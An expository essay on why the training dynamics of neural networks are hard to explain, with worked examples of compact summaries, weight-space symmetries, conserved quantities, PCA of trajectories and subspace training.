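# Why the learning dynamics of neural networks are hard to explain, and which compact summaries hold up

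## Training as movement through weight space, and three tests for a summary

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. It turns an input, such as the pixels of an image or a stretch of text, into an output, such as a label for the image or a guess at the next word. Most of the parameters are weights, which multiply signals passing from one part of the network to the next, and researchers often use the two words interchangeably. Training sets the parameters from examples. Researchers who study learning dynamics look at how the parameters change during training and how the network's behaviour changes with them. They want to know what the network learns first, why progress stalls and then resumes, and why two runs of the same recipe can produce different networks.

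Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the ingredients of a training run as an architecture, a dataset, a task and a learning rule. Engineers choose all four before the run begins. The result is hard to follow mostly because current systems have hundreds of billions of parameters. Much research therefore aims to find a few quantities that could stand in for all of them.

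### How training works

The architecture is the fixed structure of the function. In a fully connected network, the simplest kind, units are arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every output of the previous layer by a separate weight, adds the products, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative sums with zero. A convolutional network applies the same small set of weights at every position of an image. A residual network adds the input of each block of layers to the block's output, so the block only has to compute a correction. A transformer, the architecture behind large language models, works on a sequence of text fragments and uses an operation called attention to mix information between positions in proportions that depend on their content.

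The task enters through the loss, a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the correct ones. Write θ for the full list of parameters and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises when that parameter alone increases slightly. Gradient descent moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

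θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t))

Here t counts the steps and η, the learning rate, sets their size. Training repeats this line, often many thousands of times.

Computing the gradient over the whole dataset at every step takes too much computation, so engineers usually compute it on a minibatch, a small random sample of the examples. The minibatch gradient points in roughly the right direction, but its error, called minibatch noise, varies from step to step. Training with these noisy gradients is called stochastic gradient descent. Popular optimisers such as Adam and Muon modify the step further. The initial weights are also random. One number, the seed, fixes all the random choices in a run, so changing only the seed changes the initial weights and the order of the data but leaves the rest of the training setup the same.

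Weight space has one axis for each parameter, and a network at any moment is one point in it. Training moves the point, and the sequence of points it visits is the training trajectory. The loss gives each point a height. Rhee, in *The Learning Mechanics Introduction to Neural Networks*, compares the network to a ball rolling through hills and valleys, though plain gradient descent, unlike a ball, has no momentum. *Scalar Representations of Neural Network Training Dynamics* (Jiménez-González, Soriano and Lacasa, 2026) studies the trajectory of a fully connected classifier of handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, 64 hidden units and 10 outputs. Even this small network has a weight space with about 50,000 axes. Researchers who want to study a run afterwards save checkpoints, which are copies of all the parameters at chosen moments.

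Two mathematical tools, gradient flow and the Hessian, come up often. Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the learning rate shrinks towards zero and the number of steps grows in inverse proportion. In this limit, the jagged path becomes a smooth curve that satisfies dθ/dt = −∇L(θ) and can be studied with calculus. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and it gives the curvature in every direction. Its largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is the highest curvature in any direction. The digit classifier's Hessian has about 2.5 billion entries, so in practice people compute a few of its eigenvalues rather than the full matrix.

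### What a summary has to do

A summary is a rule that takes the full list of parameters at one moment and returns a few numbers. In *High-Dimensional Limit Theorems for SGD*, Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath (2022) formally define a summary as a smooth map from the parameter space to k numbers, where k stays fixed while the number of parameters grows without limit. Their examples include the loss, the overall size of a group of weights, and the correlation between the parameters and a known correct answer. Such maps are easy to invent, and three tests help to sort them.

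Fidelity is how much of the network's behaviour, or of the change in that behaviour, one can recover from the summary. It depends on what one wants to recover. The loss gives average performance but not which examples the network gets wrong. *Mode Dynamics* (2026) attempts a more demanding recovery. It describes training by a set of directions in weight space, then checks whether movement along those directions reconstructs the change in the network's outputs. Recovering the weights would not by itself show this, since a small change in the weights can alter the outputs a great deal and a large one can leave them unchanged.

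A summary has closure if its present values alone are enough to predict its later values. *Dynamical coarse-graining of neural-network training* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact criterion for smooth training laws: the summary must change at the same rate at every parameter setting that shares the same summary values. Exact closure therefore fails if two networks have the same summary values but those values change at different rates. Ben Arous and his co-authors use a looser version, which is a more realistic goal in practice. The mismatch in rates only has to vanish as the network and the data grow, and the law of the summary may include random noise.

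Transfer means that the same summary and law hold for other architectures, tasks, sizes and seeds. It comes in degrees. A law may keep its form across networks while its constants change, and then someone has to measure the constants again for each network.

A summary can do well on one test and badly on another. Jiménez-González and colleagues compress the trajectory of their digit classifier into one number per epoch (a pass through the training data), chosen so that the distances between these numbers match the distances between the corresponding networks as closely as possible. The resulting curve has some fidelity and preserves a good deal, including how tiny initial differences between runs grow. But it can't be used to forecast training, because the method places each snapshot by its distances to all the others, including later ones, so even the value for epoch 10 can't be computed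 until the run is over.

### A network with two weights

The smallest network on which one can run the tests in full has one input, one hidden unit, one output and no nonlinearity:

f(x) = abx

The weight b multiplies the input, and the weight a multiplies the result. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and correct output 1, and the loss is half the squared error, ½(ab − 1)². Every pair of weights with ab = 1 gives zero loss, so the solutions form a curve in the plane of a and b. Theorists often use this model. It is the first example in *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023), and *Convergence and Implicit Bias of Gradient Flow on Overparametrized Linear Networks* (Min, Tarmoun and colleagues, 2021) uses it as a warm-up for wider networks.

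The slope of the loss is (ab − 1)b along the a axis and (ab − 1)a along the b axis. Gradient flow moves against both slopes, so, with a prime for the rate of change in time,

a′ = (1 − ab)b and b′ = (1 − ab)a.

The natural summary is the product p = ab, since f(x) = px and p therefore fixes the output for every input. Its fidelity to the network's behaviour is perfect. By the product rule,

p′ = a′b + ab′ = (a² + b²)(1 − p).

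The product p is not closed on its own, because it determines the factor 1 − p, which is the remaining error, but not the factor a² + b². Pairs of weights with the same product can have different sums of squares.

A second quantity repairs this. Let c = a² − b², the imbalance between the two weights. Then

c′ = 2aa′ − 2bb′ = 2ab(1 − p) − 2ab(1 − p) = 0,

and c keeps its initial value for the whole run. Since (a² + b²)² = (a² − b²)² + 4a²b², it follows that a² + b² = √(c² + 4p²), and the equation for p becomes

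p′ = (1 − p)√(c² + 4p²).

The right-hand side now depends on a and b only through p and c, so knowing p and c at one moment is enough to calculate both at every later moment.

Two starting points make the difference visible. Both have p = 0.25, hence the same outputs and the same loss.

| | Balanced start | Unbalanced start |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights (a, b) | (0.5, 0.5) | (2, 0.125) |
| Product p | 0.25 | 0.25 |
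| Loss | 0.281 | 0.281 |
| Imbalance c | 0 | 3.98 |
| a² + b² | 0.5 | 4.02 |
| Initial speed p′ | 0.375 | 3.01 |
| Time until p = 0.9 | 1.65 | 0.48 |
| Final weights (a, b) | (1, 1) | (2.05, 0.49) |
| Sharpness at the end | 2 | 4.46 |

The unbalanced network starts about eight times as fast as the balanced one and reaches p = 0.9 in less than a third of the time. In the two flow equations, each weight changes at a speed proportional to the other, so a large a changes a small b quickly, while two medium-sized weights change each other more slowly. Min and colleagues describe the same effect using the loss, whose proportional rate of decrease is 2√(c² + 4p²) and so is always at least 2|c|. This minimum is about 8 for the unbalanced start. For the balanced start, the rate is 4p, which rises from 1 to 4 as the network learns.

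The two networks could not have been told apart at the start by their loss alone. They also finish at different points on the curve of solutions. They compute the same function there, but the loss curves more than twice as sharply around one point as around the other. Wang and colleagues run the same comparison with a correct output of 2. From (1, 1) and (2, ½), which both give an output of 1, they get initial speeds of 2 and 4.25.

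The example also shows that a summary can pass one test and fail another. The imbalance c is closed on its own, since it never changes, but you can't tell from its value whether the network has learned anything. The product p does show what the network has learned, but it isn't closed, because its rate of change also depends on c. Adding c to p follows a general recipe that Ben Arous and colleagues suggest: start from the quantity of interest, see what else appears in its equation of motion, and add quantities until nothing new appears. The resulting list may not be short. Here it stops at two numbers, but the network has only two weights, so the pair is closed without being any smaller, as Wang and colleagues point out for their own version of it. Because p and c determine the weights up to a simultaneous change of sign in a and b, the pair is a better coordinate system for the plane but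 hardly a compression.

The results on transfer are mixed. A different target y changes only the error factor, from 1 − p to y − p. But real training takes finite steps, which break the conservation of c. Hofmann (2026), in *The Map Behind the Flow*, derives the exact change for this loss, in which one step of gradient descent multiplies the imbalance by 1 − η²(1 − p)². With η = 0.1, the unbalanced network loses about 0.6 per cent of its imbalance in the first step, and the imbalance stops shrinking once the error is zero. A survey, *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), also mentions that imbalance has been observed to decay exponentially in small two-layer networks at large learning rates. Yet in Hofmann's equations the next values of p and c still depend only on the current ones, so conservation is convenient but not necessary for the pair to stay closed.

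The summary works less well in larger models. Hofmann also treats a model in which one of the two weights becomes a list of numbers. The update of the imbalance then gains a term that depends on the angle between that list and the error, so the size of the error and the imbalance no longer determine what happens next. In wider linear networks, the imbalance becomes a matrix. Gradient flow still conserves it, but the speed of learning now depends on the target as well, and Min and colleagues replace their exact formula with a lower bound. Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, find conserved quantities even in the attention layers of transformers, though a conserved quantity alone, like c alone, need not reveal anything about what the network does.

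Simon and colleagues still expect a theory of deep learning built on coarse statistics of this kind, and in some idealised networks with many weights, equations do predict how a few quantities change from those quantities alone. The two-weight network doesn't show whether they are right, because it had so little to compress. Can a few numbers, like the pair (p, c), summarise the billions of weights in a real network?

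## Why a full record of the weights is not an explanation

Engineers write a neural network's update rule themselves and can save every weight, gradient and output during training, yet its learning is still hard to explain. Simon and colleagues count this access as a reason for optimism, because in many complex systems scientists first have to infer the equations of motion from observations. They think the obstacle is complexity rather than a lack of information. The weights affect one another's changes nonlinearly, in a space with a huge number of dimensions, and no one has yet found a simple description of the data that drive those changes.

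The argument from there to the need for a summary runs as follows:

1. Engineers know the update rule and can record every weight.
2. An explanation of training must be short enough for a person to reason with, and it must answer "what if" questions, such as what would have changed at half the learning rate.
3. The record is not short and does not answer such questions.
4. So the record does not explain the training.

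The first premise holds in principle, though storage limits it in practice. For a language model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, one checkpoint takes 14 gigabytes and 1,000 checkpoints take 14 terabytes. If the run lasts 100,000 steps, those checkpoints still leave out 99 of every 100 steps. Someone reading one weight per second would need about 220 years to read a single checkpoint, so the first half of premise 3 holds.

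A checkpoint does support some experiments. You can delete a neuron and see how the outputs change, or resume training from that point with a different learning rate. But when training resumes, the result comes from running the update rule, and the stored weights only supply the starting point. The record itself covers one learning rate, one dataset and one seed.

Premise 2 is the easiest to dispute, because the full list of weights has perfect fidelity and, together with the optimiser's memory and the coming minibatches, perfect closure. One could therefore argue that the record leaves nothing to explain, and that we want something shorter only because human readers are limited. This is partly right, but a computer with only the record couldn't work out what would have happened at half the learning rate either.

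### A short recipe that still has to be run

The argument is harder to make about the training script, the data and the seed. Together they reproduce a run exactly if the hardware and software do the arithmetic in the same order each time, and they are much smaller than the trajectory. Suppose the 7-billion-weight model learns from a trillion text fragments at 2 bytes each. The data then take 2 terabytes, while a complete trajectory of 100,000 steps would take 1,400. The script adds almost nothing to the 2 terabytes, and a person can read it in an afternoon. A researcher can even use it to answer "what if" questions, for example by halving the learning rate and running the training again.

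This recipe meets both conditions in premise 2 if we are lenient about the data. Yet nobody can tell from reading it when the loss will stall or what the network will learn first. To find out, we have to do the whole run, which produces another 1,400-terabyte trajectory. The premise must therefore also require that an explanation let us answer such questions with much less work than the experiment itself. The equations for the two-weight network meet this requirement, since we can see from them that the unbalanced start is faster without simulating either run.

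Under the stricter wording, some questions may have no explanation, because no method predicts the outcome faster than training the network. The argument shows that neither the record nor the recipe is an explanation, but it doesn't show that one exists.

### A compact rule and a trained network that is not compact

Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. After training, millions of weights contain what the network has learned. Researchers can inspect all of them but still can't say how it tells a cat from a dog. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) doubt that a better explanation of the trained network exists, and they recommend settling for the code that defines the network and how it learns.

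Lillicrap and Kording argue that some tasks don't compress. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go. They suppose that Go's rules have a heavy tail, meaning that any small set of them leaves out much of what a player needs. Much of what people know about the world is similar. Balloons are made of rubber or foil, clowns hold them, and a famous song has red ones. No principle yields these facts, so a system that knows them has to store them. As evidence, they cite attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. These attempts had stalled at about 100,000 free parameters, and people couldn't understand the shrunken networks either. That figure reflects the methods of 2019, so smaller networks may be possible.

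Lillicrap and Kording also explain why a brain may be harder to summarize than a gas. Temperature and pressure predict what matters about a gas without anyone tracking its atoms, but those atoms are identical and retain little of their history. Each cell in a brain may be unique and may carry effects of the animal's whole life. Their argument is about brains, but it also applies to trained networks, because each weight depends on a long history of examples.

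Simon and colleagues nevertheless want a physics-like theory of learning, which they call "learning mechanics". It should start from first principles and make numerical predictions that experiments can refute. They want it to describe aggregate statistics, such as the average loss or the sharpness, because a description of every detail would be as large as the system itself.

This reply requires less of a compact description than Lillicrap and Kording do. They claim that no compact description can do the network's job, such as playing Go well. A law for how fast the loss falls doesn't have to do that job, so both positions can be true. The remaining question is whether the aggregate statistics include what one wanted to know.

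### Objections to a learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues answer several objections to their programme, including that capable people have spent decades looking for a theory without success. They reply that the large networks worth explaining are recent, that experiments on them are quick, and that other sciences also took decades. These are reasons for patience, but not evidence that a theory is coming.

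Another objection is that theorists understand only very simple networks, which are very different from language models. Simon and his co-authors largely concede this and point to theories of separate parts of training. Their best example is about the learning rate, whose best value falls as a transformer gets wider under the usual conventions. The maximal update parameterisation instead sets how learning rates and initial weights should scale with width, and the best learning rate then stays nearly constant. Engineers can therefore tune it on a small model and reuse the value in a large one. This lets them answer a "what if" question with a fraction of the computation the experiment would take, as the stricter premise requires. However, the underlying theory describes infinitely wide networks, and its proponents admit that it doesn't fully explain how well the method works at practical widths.

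*Quick paper review*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, also treats this method as the notable exception, but gives theory less credit for it. The reviewer says one can find the scaling by experiment or derive it from toy models. Most other work in the field has explained already known effects, and the deep learning engineers the reviewer consulted had not found the academic theory useful for language models.

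The reviewer's more basic complaint is that learning mechanics offers no hope of recovering the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so it can't serve as a rigorous tool for auditing that network. Simon and colleagues accept a division of labour. They compare their theory to physics, mechanistic interpretability (which tries to reverse-engineer the mechanisms inside trained networks) to biology, and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology. By that comparison, the reviewer is right that even a successful learning mechanics would not be a theory of deep learning as a whole.

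Others think the missing theory is about data. A commenter on the review said that sophisticated mathematics has failed to connect with leading language models, and took this as a sign that the important complexity is in their training data. The reviewer answered that the learning process must matter too, since a rock learns nothing from any amount of data, and asked why an adequate explanation has to exist at all. Simon and his co-authors say the field needs theories of both data and learning. They have no proof that either exists, and base their case on the partial successes so far. In response to the worry that AI systems will understand themselves before people do, they say that they expect human experts to remain involved and that anyone who oversees such systems will want a theory people can read.

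### Why single weights are poor coordinates

Even for someone with the patience to read the whole record, single weights would still be the wrong thing to look at, because many different sets of weights compute the same function. Take a fully connected network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's function unchanged. The 512 neurons have 512! orderings, about 10^1166, and each ordering is a different point in weight space. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number for ResNet50, a residual network of 50 layers, at about 10^55,109.

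These reorderings, or permutations, cause no problem within a single run, because each neuron keeps its position throughout, but they complicate comparisons between runs. The weight from input 7 to neuron 30 has no natural counterpart in a run with another seed, where a neuron with a similar role may be in position 411. A law about that particular weight could therefore never transfer to other runs.

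A second freedom affects even a single run. Multiplying all the weights into a ReLU neuron by 10 and dividing all the weights out of it by 10 leaves the function unchanged, because scaling ReLU's input by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor. The size of a single weight therefore means little unless you know the sizes of the weights on the other side of the neuron.

Alignment methods handle the permutations by reordering the neurons of one trained network to match another as closely as possible. Ainsworth and colleagues describe three. The first feeds both networks the same examples and pairs neurons that respond alike. The second ignores the data and looks for the reordering that brings the two lists of weights closest together. With more than two layers of weights, no efficient algorithm is known for finding the best reordering exactly, because the order of one layer affects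 the match in the next. The method therefore improves one layer at a time while holding the others fixed, and repeats until nothing changes. This usually takes seconds to a few minutes. The third method adjusts the reordering by training it on the loss, which gives better matches but takes much more computation.

To test a match, they measure the loss along the straight line between the two sets of weights. The loss barrier is the most that the loss rises above a linear interpolation between its values at the two ends. Without alignment, the barrier was large. After alignment, it vanished for fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it vanished for residual networks much wider than usual but not for those of standard width. On ImageNet, it shrank by 67 per cent.

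These results support a conjecture by Entezari and colleagues that most networks found by stochastic gradient descent lie in a single valley of the loss once their units are suitably reordered, but only for wide networks late in training. Ainsworth and his co-authors couldn't remove the loss barrier between networks early in training, and they constructed by hand a pair of solutions that no reordering connects. When a search fails to find a reordering that removes the barrier, that is weak evidence that none exists, because so many orderings remain untried.

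To align many networks at once, the original procedure matches each network to the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may have a high loss, and proposes instead merging the networks in pairs, then merging the results in pairs. Alignment makes two networks comparable weight by weight, but it doesn't reduce the number of weights or show what either network does.

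### Conserved quantities

Rescaling differs from reordering in that one can do it by any amount, however small. Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Mechanics*, use such continuous symmetries to find combinations of weights with simple laws of motion. The derivation for a ReLU neuron takes three steps. Write u for the list of its incoming weights and v for the outgoing ones, and multiply u by α while dividing v by α. The loss doesn't change, so its derivative with respect to α is zero, and at α = 1 this gives

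u·∇ᵤL − v·∇ᵥL = 0,

where the dot multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Under gradient flow u′ = −∇ᵤL and v′ = −∇ᵥL. Hence

(|u|² − |v|²)′ = −2(u·∇ᵤL − v·∇ᵥL) = 0.

The sum of the squared incoming weights minus the sum of the squared outgoing weights stays constant. With one incoming and one outgoing weight, this difference is the imbalance of the two-weight network, up to sign.

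Other common components also have symmetries. The softmax function turns a network's final scores into probabilities, and adding the same constant to every score leaves those probabilities unchanged. Batch normalisation shifts and scales each neuron's signal to a standard mean and spread, so the overall size of the weights before it doesn't affect its output.

| Symmetry | Change that leaves the outputs alone | Constant under gradient flow |
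|---|---|---|
| Translation (before softmax) | Add one number to all weights from the same neuron to the scores | Sum of those weights |
| Scale (before batch normalisation) | Multiply the neuron's incoming weights and bias by one positive number | Sum of their squares |
| Rescaling (around a ReLU neuron) | Multiply incoming weights by α, divide outgoing ones by α | Difference between the two sums of squares |

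Real training breaks these laws through its finite steps, as in the two-weight network, and often also through weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Kunin and colleagues derive what happens instead. With weight decay of strength λ, the sum in the first row shrinks as e^(−λt). For the second row, with w for the weights and g for their gradient, they obtain

(|w|²)′ = −2λ|w|² + η|g|².

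Weight decay shrinks the weight vector w. Each finite gradient step lengthens it, because the gradient g is at right angles to w. When the two effects balance, the ratio |g|/|w| settles at √(2λ/η) whatever the dataset, although minibatch noise modifies this result.

The group compared its formulas with measurements on VGG-16, a convolutional network for images, and found a nearly perfect match. In a version with batch normalisation, the formulas cover 12,751 combinations of weights. Single weights moved erratically during training, but the sums of squares for whole channels (the convolutional counterpart of neurons) followed smooth curves. These results are evidence for the aggregate approach in a network of practical size.

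But the later values of most of these combinations can't be computed from their initial values alone. The sums in the first row are the only exceptions. Computing |w|² at a later time, for example, also requires the size of the gradient at every moment until then, which the group measured during the run.

Fidelity is a more serious weakness, as it was for the imbalance of the two-weight network. We can choose α to give a ReLU neuron any imbalance without changing the function the network computes, as long as the neuron has at least one nonzero incoming weight and one nonzero outgoing weight.

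### What remains without the symmetries

Removing symmetry probably leaves most of the complexity in place. *Symmetry Breaking at the Edge of Stability via Central Flow Analysis* (Elosegui Borras and Arvanitidis, 2026) draws on an earlier proof that the architecture of a two-layer ReLU network alone gives exactly one independent conservation law per hidden neuron. The paper also shows that these laws can fail at large learning rates, where the weights oscillate.

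The network with 512 hidden neurons has 524,288 weights and, under gradient flow, 512 conserved quantities. Fixing all the conserved quantities still leaves 523,776 dimensions in which the weights can move during training.

Ignoring permutations saves even less space, even though there are so many of them. If C equally likely settings of the weights compute the same function, a storage format that doesn't record which one was used saves log₂C bits. For 512! orderings, that is about 3,900 bits. The weights take up 8.4 million bits at 16 bits each, so the saving is about 0.05 per cent.

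Some networks have larger symmetries than rescaling. In *Getting Free Bits Back from Rotational Symmetries in LLMs*, He, Flamich and Hernández-Lobato (2024) worked with language models that another method, SliceGPT, had already trimmed. In these models, one can rotate the signals between blocks and adjust the neighbouring weights to compensate. A rotation of D signals has D(D − 1)/2 adjustable angles, compared with D adjustable factors for rescaling D neurons. Even so, a format that uses no bits to record the choice of rotation reduced storage by only 3 to 5 per cent. Standard transformers lack this rotational freedom because their skip connections tie each block's coordinates to those of the next.

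Storage is a crude measure of complexity, and there may be other redundancies. Ainsworth and colleagues suspect there are, because narrow networks train in similar ways even when they can find no reordering of the neurons that connects them. But the known exact symmetries reduce the storage needed by a few per cent at most. A summary that people can use therefore has to discard some differences that change the network's function, and it works only if those differences hardly matter for the question being asked.

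## Does training move in only a few directions of weight space?

One way to discard differences between networks is to keep a few directions of weight space and ignore movement along all the others. Researchers often describe training as low-dimensional in roughly this sense, but the phrase covers at least four claims:

- In a plot, the training trajectory looks flat.
- The gradient lies mostly in a few directions.
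- Training still works inside a small subspace (a flat slice of weight space, such as a line or a plane).
- The total change in the weights has low rank, or leaves most weights alone.

The directions differ from claim to claim, so evidence for one can be irrelevant to another, or even count against it.

### Flat plots and random walks

Researchers usually use principal component analysis (PCA) to plot a trajectory that has millions of coordinates. The first principal component is the direction along which the checkpoints, treated as points, spread out most around their mean. The second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Each component accounts for a share of the variance, which is the average squared distance of the checkpoints from their mean. If the first two components account for most of the variance, a two-dimensional plot captures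 most of the movement.

For neural networks they often do. But Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, showed that a random walk, in which every step goes in a fresh random direction, looks just as flat. Suppose the walk has n steps and the space has far more than n dimensions. The steps are then almost at right angles to one another, so the squared distance between two points of the walk is proportional to the number of steps between them. Every such walk therefore has nearly the same shape. The position along its k-th component is a cosine wave in time, with a variance proportional to 1/(1 − cos(πk/n)), and for a long walk this is proportional to 1/k². The shares have to add up to 1, and 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6, so the k-th component has the share

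6/(π²k²).

The first three principal components explain about 61, 15 and 7 per cent of the variance, so a walk that takes each step in a new direction appears to move mostly along one line. Plotting the second component against the first gives a parabola, which is easy to mistake for structure.

In *Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2021) saved a small residual network after each of 30 epochs and found that five principal components captured over 90 per cent of the variance. A random walk sampled 30 times would have about 89 per cent of its variance in its first five, so this result on its own is weak evidence that training moves in only a few directions. Their better evidence comes from training inside the subspace.

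Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein compared the formula with a residual network of about 25 million weights as it trained on ImageNet. They recorded the weights at every step during 1,500-step stretches at the beginning, middle and end of the run. The variances resembled those of a random walk, except that the first component's variance was larger, particularly at the end, which they describe as a random walk with drift. The drift is real structure, but the variances are not evidence that the rest of the movement is confined to a few directions.

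Some later work compares the training trajectory with a random walk. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) does this for grokking, in which a network fits its training examples early and only much later handles new ones correctly. The first principal component of the attention weights' trajectory accounted for 68 to 83 per cent of the variance, 5 to 20 standard deviations above the random-walk baseline. The concentration is therefore real, but it is less striking given that a random walk would already have about 61 per cent of its variance in the first component.

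The right baseline also depends on the method. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) describes a small transformer's path as overwhelmingly one-dimensional, but it measures movement from the starting point rather than from the average, to avoid subtracting the steady drift. Measured this way, the first component of a long random walk already has a share of 81 per cent (8/π²). *Extra-Merge* (2026) reports a share of over 94 per cent for one component during language-model pre-training, but it analyses averages of neighbouring checkpoints. Averaging suppresses oscillation, so this figure describes the slow drift that remains rather than the path the optimiser takes.

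A better check of fidelity is to rebuild the trained network from a few components and measure its accuracy. In *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (2026), also on grokking, two to six components were enough to recover 95 per cent of the original accuracy in models of up to 2.2 million parameters, but some models needed more than 30 to recover 99 per cent.

### Where the gradient points and where the loss falls

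When a network learns to sort inputs into k classes, about k eigenvalues of its Hessian are usually much larger than the rest. The loss curves most sharply along the corresponding directions, which span the dominant subspace. The directions at right angles to this subspace form the bulk.

Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, measured how much of the gradient's squared length lies in the dominant subspace. They used a fully connected network on handwritten digits, and a small convolutional network and an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. Each task has 10 classes, so the dominant subspace has 10 dimensions. The fraction started small and quickly rose close to 1. In the fully connected network, this means that nearly the whole gradient lay in 10 of about 90,000 directions. After about 100 steps, the dominant subspace changed little over long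 periods, while the subspace spanned by the next 10 directions kept changing.

From this they suggested that gradient descent may happen mostly in the dominant subspace. A small step of −ηg, where g is the gradient, changes the loss by about −η|g|². If 10 directions contain nearly all of |g|², dropping the others should hardly slow the descent.

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) trained a fully connected network on 5,000 handwritten digits, a convolutional network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and a transformer on 1,000 sentences from film reviews, labelled positive or negative. Once the gradient lay almost entirely in the dominant subspace, they continued each run in three ways. The first used ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The second kept only the part of each update inside the dominant subspace, which they recomputed at every step. The third removed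 that part and kept the rest.

When only the dominant part of each update was kept, the loss stopped falling and eventually crept up. Training with only the bulk part went as well as before, even though this discarded most of each update. Both networks still had more to learn at the switch, when training accuracy was about 53 per cent for the convolutional network and 69 per cent for the transformer.

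How can most of the gradient be useless? Song and colleagues explain it with a loss of two variables,

L = ½(1000x² + y²).

When the network is at x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the slopes are 10 and 0.5, so the gradient points almost exactly along x. Yet x contributes only 0.05 to the loss, while y contributes 0.125. With a learning rate of 0.0001, one step of gradient descent shrinks x by 10 per cent. But in their model, the minibatch noise at this point also moves x by 0.005 in either direction. The two effects balance when x is typically about 0.01 away from zero, so the noise keeps undoing the descent along x. Along y, a step removes only 0.01 per cent of the distance, but this progress accumulates, and after 10,000 steps y has fallen to about 0.18.

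The loss in this example is shaped like a valley with steep walls and a gently sloping floor. Noise pushes the network slightly up a wall, and the gradient then points mainly back down the wall, although the long-term progress is along the floor. The argument from −η|g|² includes the descent from the wall but omits the noise that pushes the network back up.

If this is right, the alignment should disappear without noise. When Song and colleagues switched to full-batch gradients, the fraction of the gradient in the dominant subspace did fall almost to zero, and it rose again when they switched back. Yet the runs with and without noise followed nearly the same path through weight space. At large learning rates, the gradient aligns with the dominant subspace even without noise, because the weights oscillate along the sharp directions. There too, following only the part of the gradient in that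 subspace failed to reduce the loss.

Other groups have found similar results. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) repeats the test with several workers that train copies of a network and periodically average them. Training stalled or diverged with only dominant-subspace updates, but closely matched normal training with only bulk updates. In *BSFA* (2025), scaling the dominant part of the update up or down barely affected training speed, while scaling the bulk part affected it a lot. However, the sharp directions can't always be ignored. *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025) finds that training with only bulk updates from the start often becomes unstable at larger learning rates.

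In language models, it is also unclear which few directions to follow. Thomas (2026), in *No Subspace to Track*, examined GaLore, an optimiser that saves memory by keeping only the leading directions of each weight matrix's gradient and periodically recomputing them. In a model with 160 million parameters, he split a batch of text in half and calculated the top 128 directions for each half at the same training step. On average, only about 39 of the 128 directions were reproducible. The two sets differed almost as much as sets calculated a refresh interval apart, so most of the subspace's apparent movement between refreshes was sampling error.

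The cause is how the gradient's size is spread across directions. A few to about 20 directions contain half of its squared size, and the rest is in a long tail where each direction is barely weaker than the one before. At the 128th direction, the ratio between neighbours is about 1.005, so a slightly different sample changes their order. Averaging more gradients does not help much, since most of the tail appears to be real signal. Thomas found the same pattern in four model families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The small group of strong directions is consistent with Gur-Ari and colleagues' finding but leaves out much of the gradient.

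### Training inside a chosen subspace

Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, asked how few directions are enough if one picks them at random. They wrote the weights as

θ = θ₀ + Pz,

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed set of d random directions, and z is a list of d adjustable numbers. Training changes only z. They increased d until the network reached 90 per cent of the performance of an ordinarily trained one, and called that value of d the intrinsic dimension of the problem.

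A toy problem with 1,000 parameters shows why this can work. The first hundred parameters must add up to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on. These 10 conditions leave 990 directions in which the parameters can move without spoiling a solution. A random 10-dimensional subspace will then almost certainly contain a solution, much as a random plane in three-dimensional space almost certainly crosses a given line.

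| Task and network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum, fully connected | 562 | 4 |
| Handwritten digits, convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
| Handwritten digits, fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| Digits with random labels, fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| ImageNet, convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

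For digits with random labels, the network has to memorise each answer, so the threshold refers to accuracy on the training examples. The intrinsic dimension is then about 250 times as large as for real labels. It also depends on setting the threshold at 90 per cent. When the threshold was instead performance indistinguishable from the ordinary network's, the dimension varied widely and was sometimes nearly as large as the number of parameters.

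The 750 directions are arbitrary, and another random set would do about as well. Their number measures how plentiful the solutions are, not how many directions ordinary training on digits moves in. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) builds on this idea by defining intrinsic dimension as the number of parameters minus the dimension of the set of solutions.

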